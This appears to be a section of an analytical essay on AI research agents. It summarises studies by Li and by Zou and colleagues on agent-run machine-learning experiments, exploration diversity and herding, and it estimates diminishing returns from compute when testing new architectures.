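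In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) gave two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the task of detecting collisions in dashcam videos. They completed 10,469 experiments over 27 days on up to 16 H100s. The training took 3,227 GPU-hours, which would cost $5,000–10,000 at the prices Denain and Wu assume. A group with four H100s could have done the same training in about five weeks.

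Li asked whether the agents explored different architectures or merely adjusted settings. Among 838 experiments, the choice of architecture accounted for 94% of the variation in scores, but this falls to 50% when each architecture contributes the same number of experiments. Most of the effect came from which ready-made model the agents chose to turn video frames into numbers. Once they were using the best of these, V-JEPA 2, the choice of network on top of it explained only 3.5% of the variation. V-JEPA 2 comes from Meta, so the agents' most important decision was which company-trained model to use.

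The agents found good combinations faster than random choice did. Designs were scored by average precision, which measures how well a model ranks real collisions above other clips. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random designs. After 100 experiments, the gap had halved. These scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's headline result, in which the best design of the whole project scored only 0.9245.

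The agents were also poor at noticing their own mistakes. When an experiment crashed, they usually repaired it, and 52 of 64 automatic repairs worked the first time. But people had to find four errors that caused no crash and affected most of the experiments. One made the program test models on the wrong examples, and another made it ignore the agents' choice of training objective. An inexperienced group that relies on agents could easily publish thousands of results from a faulty program.

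Agents can herd as well. The two agents saw the same leaderboard. They began by exploring quite differently but became more alike as both moved towards V-JEPA 2. Variety increased again partly because Li's instructions required it. The evidence is incomplete because 78% of the experiments had no reliable record of which agent proposed them, and the agents may simply have agreed on the best option. Still, if thousands of groups use agents built on the same few language models, the agents' mistakes will be less independent than those of thousands of people.

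### Whether agents should explore widely

Two versions of one research project give different answers to this question. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, first tested three agents on eight machine learning problems, such as learning from few examples. Each agent had up to 100 attempts per run. The team converted the code from each attempt into a list of numbers $e_t$ and measured diversity as the average distance from the centre $\bar e$:

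$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert e_t - \bar e \rVert$$

In this version, which the team first posted in October 2025 and revised in February 2026, more diverse runs tended to do better on five of the eight problems, though the evidence was weak for some of the five. The comparison was also uneven because the least diverse agent, Claude Code, completed only 7% of its attempts on average. Stopping early could explain both its low diversity and its poor results.

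In May 2026 the team published a larger version with 18 problems and six agents, this time all using the same language model and code editor. Across 324 runs, Zou and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between the same measure of diversity and the final improvement, too weak to rule out chance. A simple agent that keeps a change only if it raises the score improved the baselines by 0.192 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. The most complicated agent, which explores many branches, improved them by 0.193.

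The newer experiment is better controlled, but it doesn't settle whether diversity helps. The team calculated a single correlation across all 18 problems, although typical improvements ranged from about 0.01 on some problems to about 0.9 on one. Such large differences between problems can hide a moderate benefit of diversity within each one, which is what the earlier version measured.

The team's explanation is that exploring helps more on some problems than on others. The simple agent did best where small changes often helped, and it got stuck where they rarely did. An agent that starts with small changes and explores more widely once it stops improving reached 0.208. That result is only suggestive, because the team designed this agent after seeing how the others had done on the same problems. If human researchers are in a similar position, following the leading design does little harm to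 a field while small changes still bring improvements, but does more harm once they don't.

Agents that used more tokens did no better than others. This is weak evidence about unequal resources, since every agent had the same number of attempts on similar hardware. No agent in either study was asked to invent a language-model architecture and train it at scale.

### Why more experiments bring diminishing returns

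A rough calculation suggests how large the gap between universities and companies would be if agents could supply any number of new designs and the code for them. If each design needs the one-day *ArchSpace* test, a university group with four H100s can test about 350 designs a year, and a company that assigns 10,000 H100s to the task can test about 875,000. If the designs' true quality follows a bell curve and the tests are perfect, the university's best design will be about 2.9 standard deviations above the average, and the company's about 4.8. The company has 2,500 times as much compute, but its best design beats the average by only about two-thirds more.

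The company's advantage would be larger if a few designs were exceptionally good, because finding one would require testing a great many. It would also be larger if the tests were noisy, because many of the designs that look best in a small test would then owe their scores to luck, and both groups would need second-phase runs to identify them. The university has enough computing power for about 30 of those runs a year if it does nothing else.
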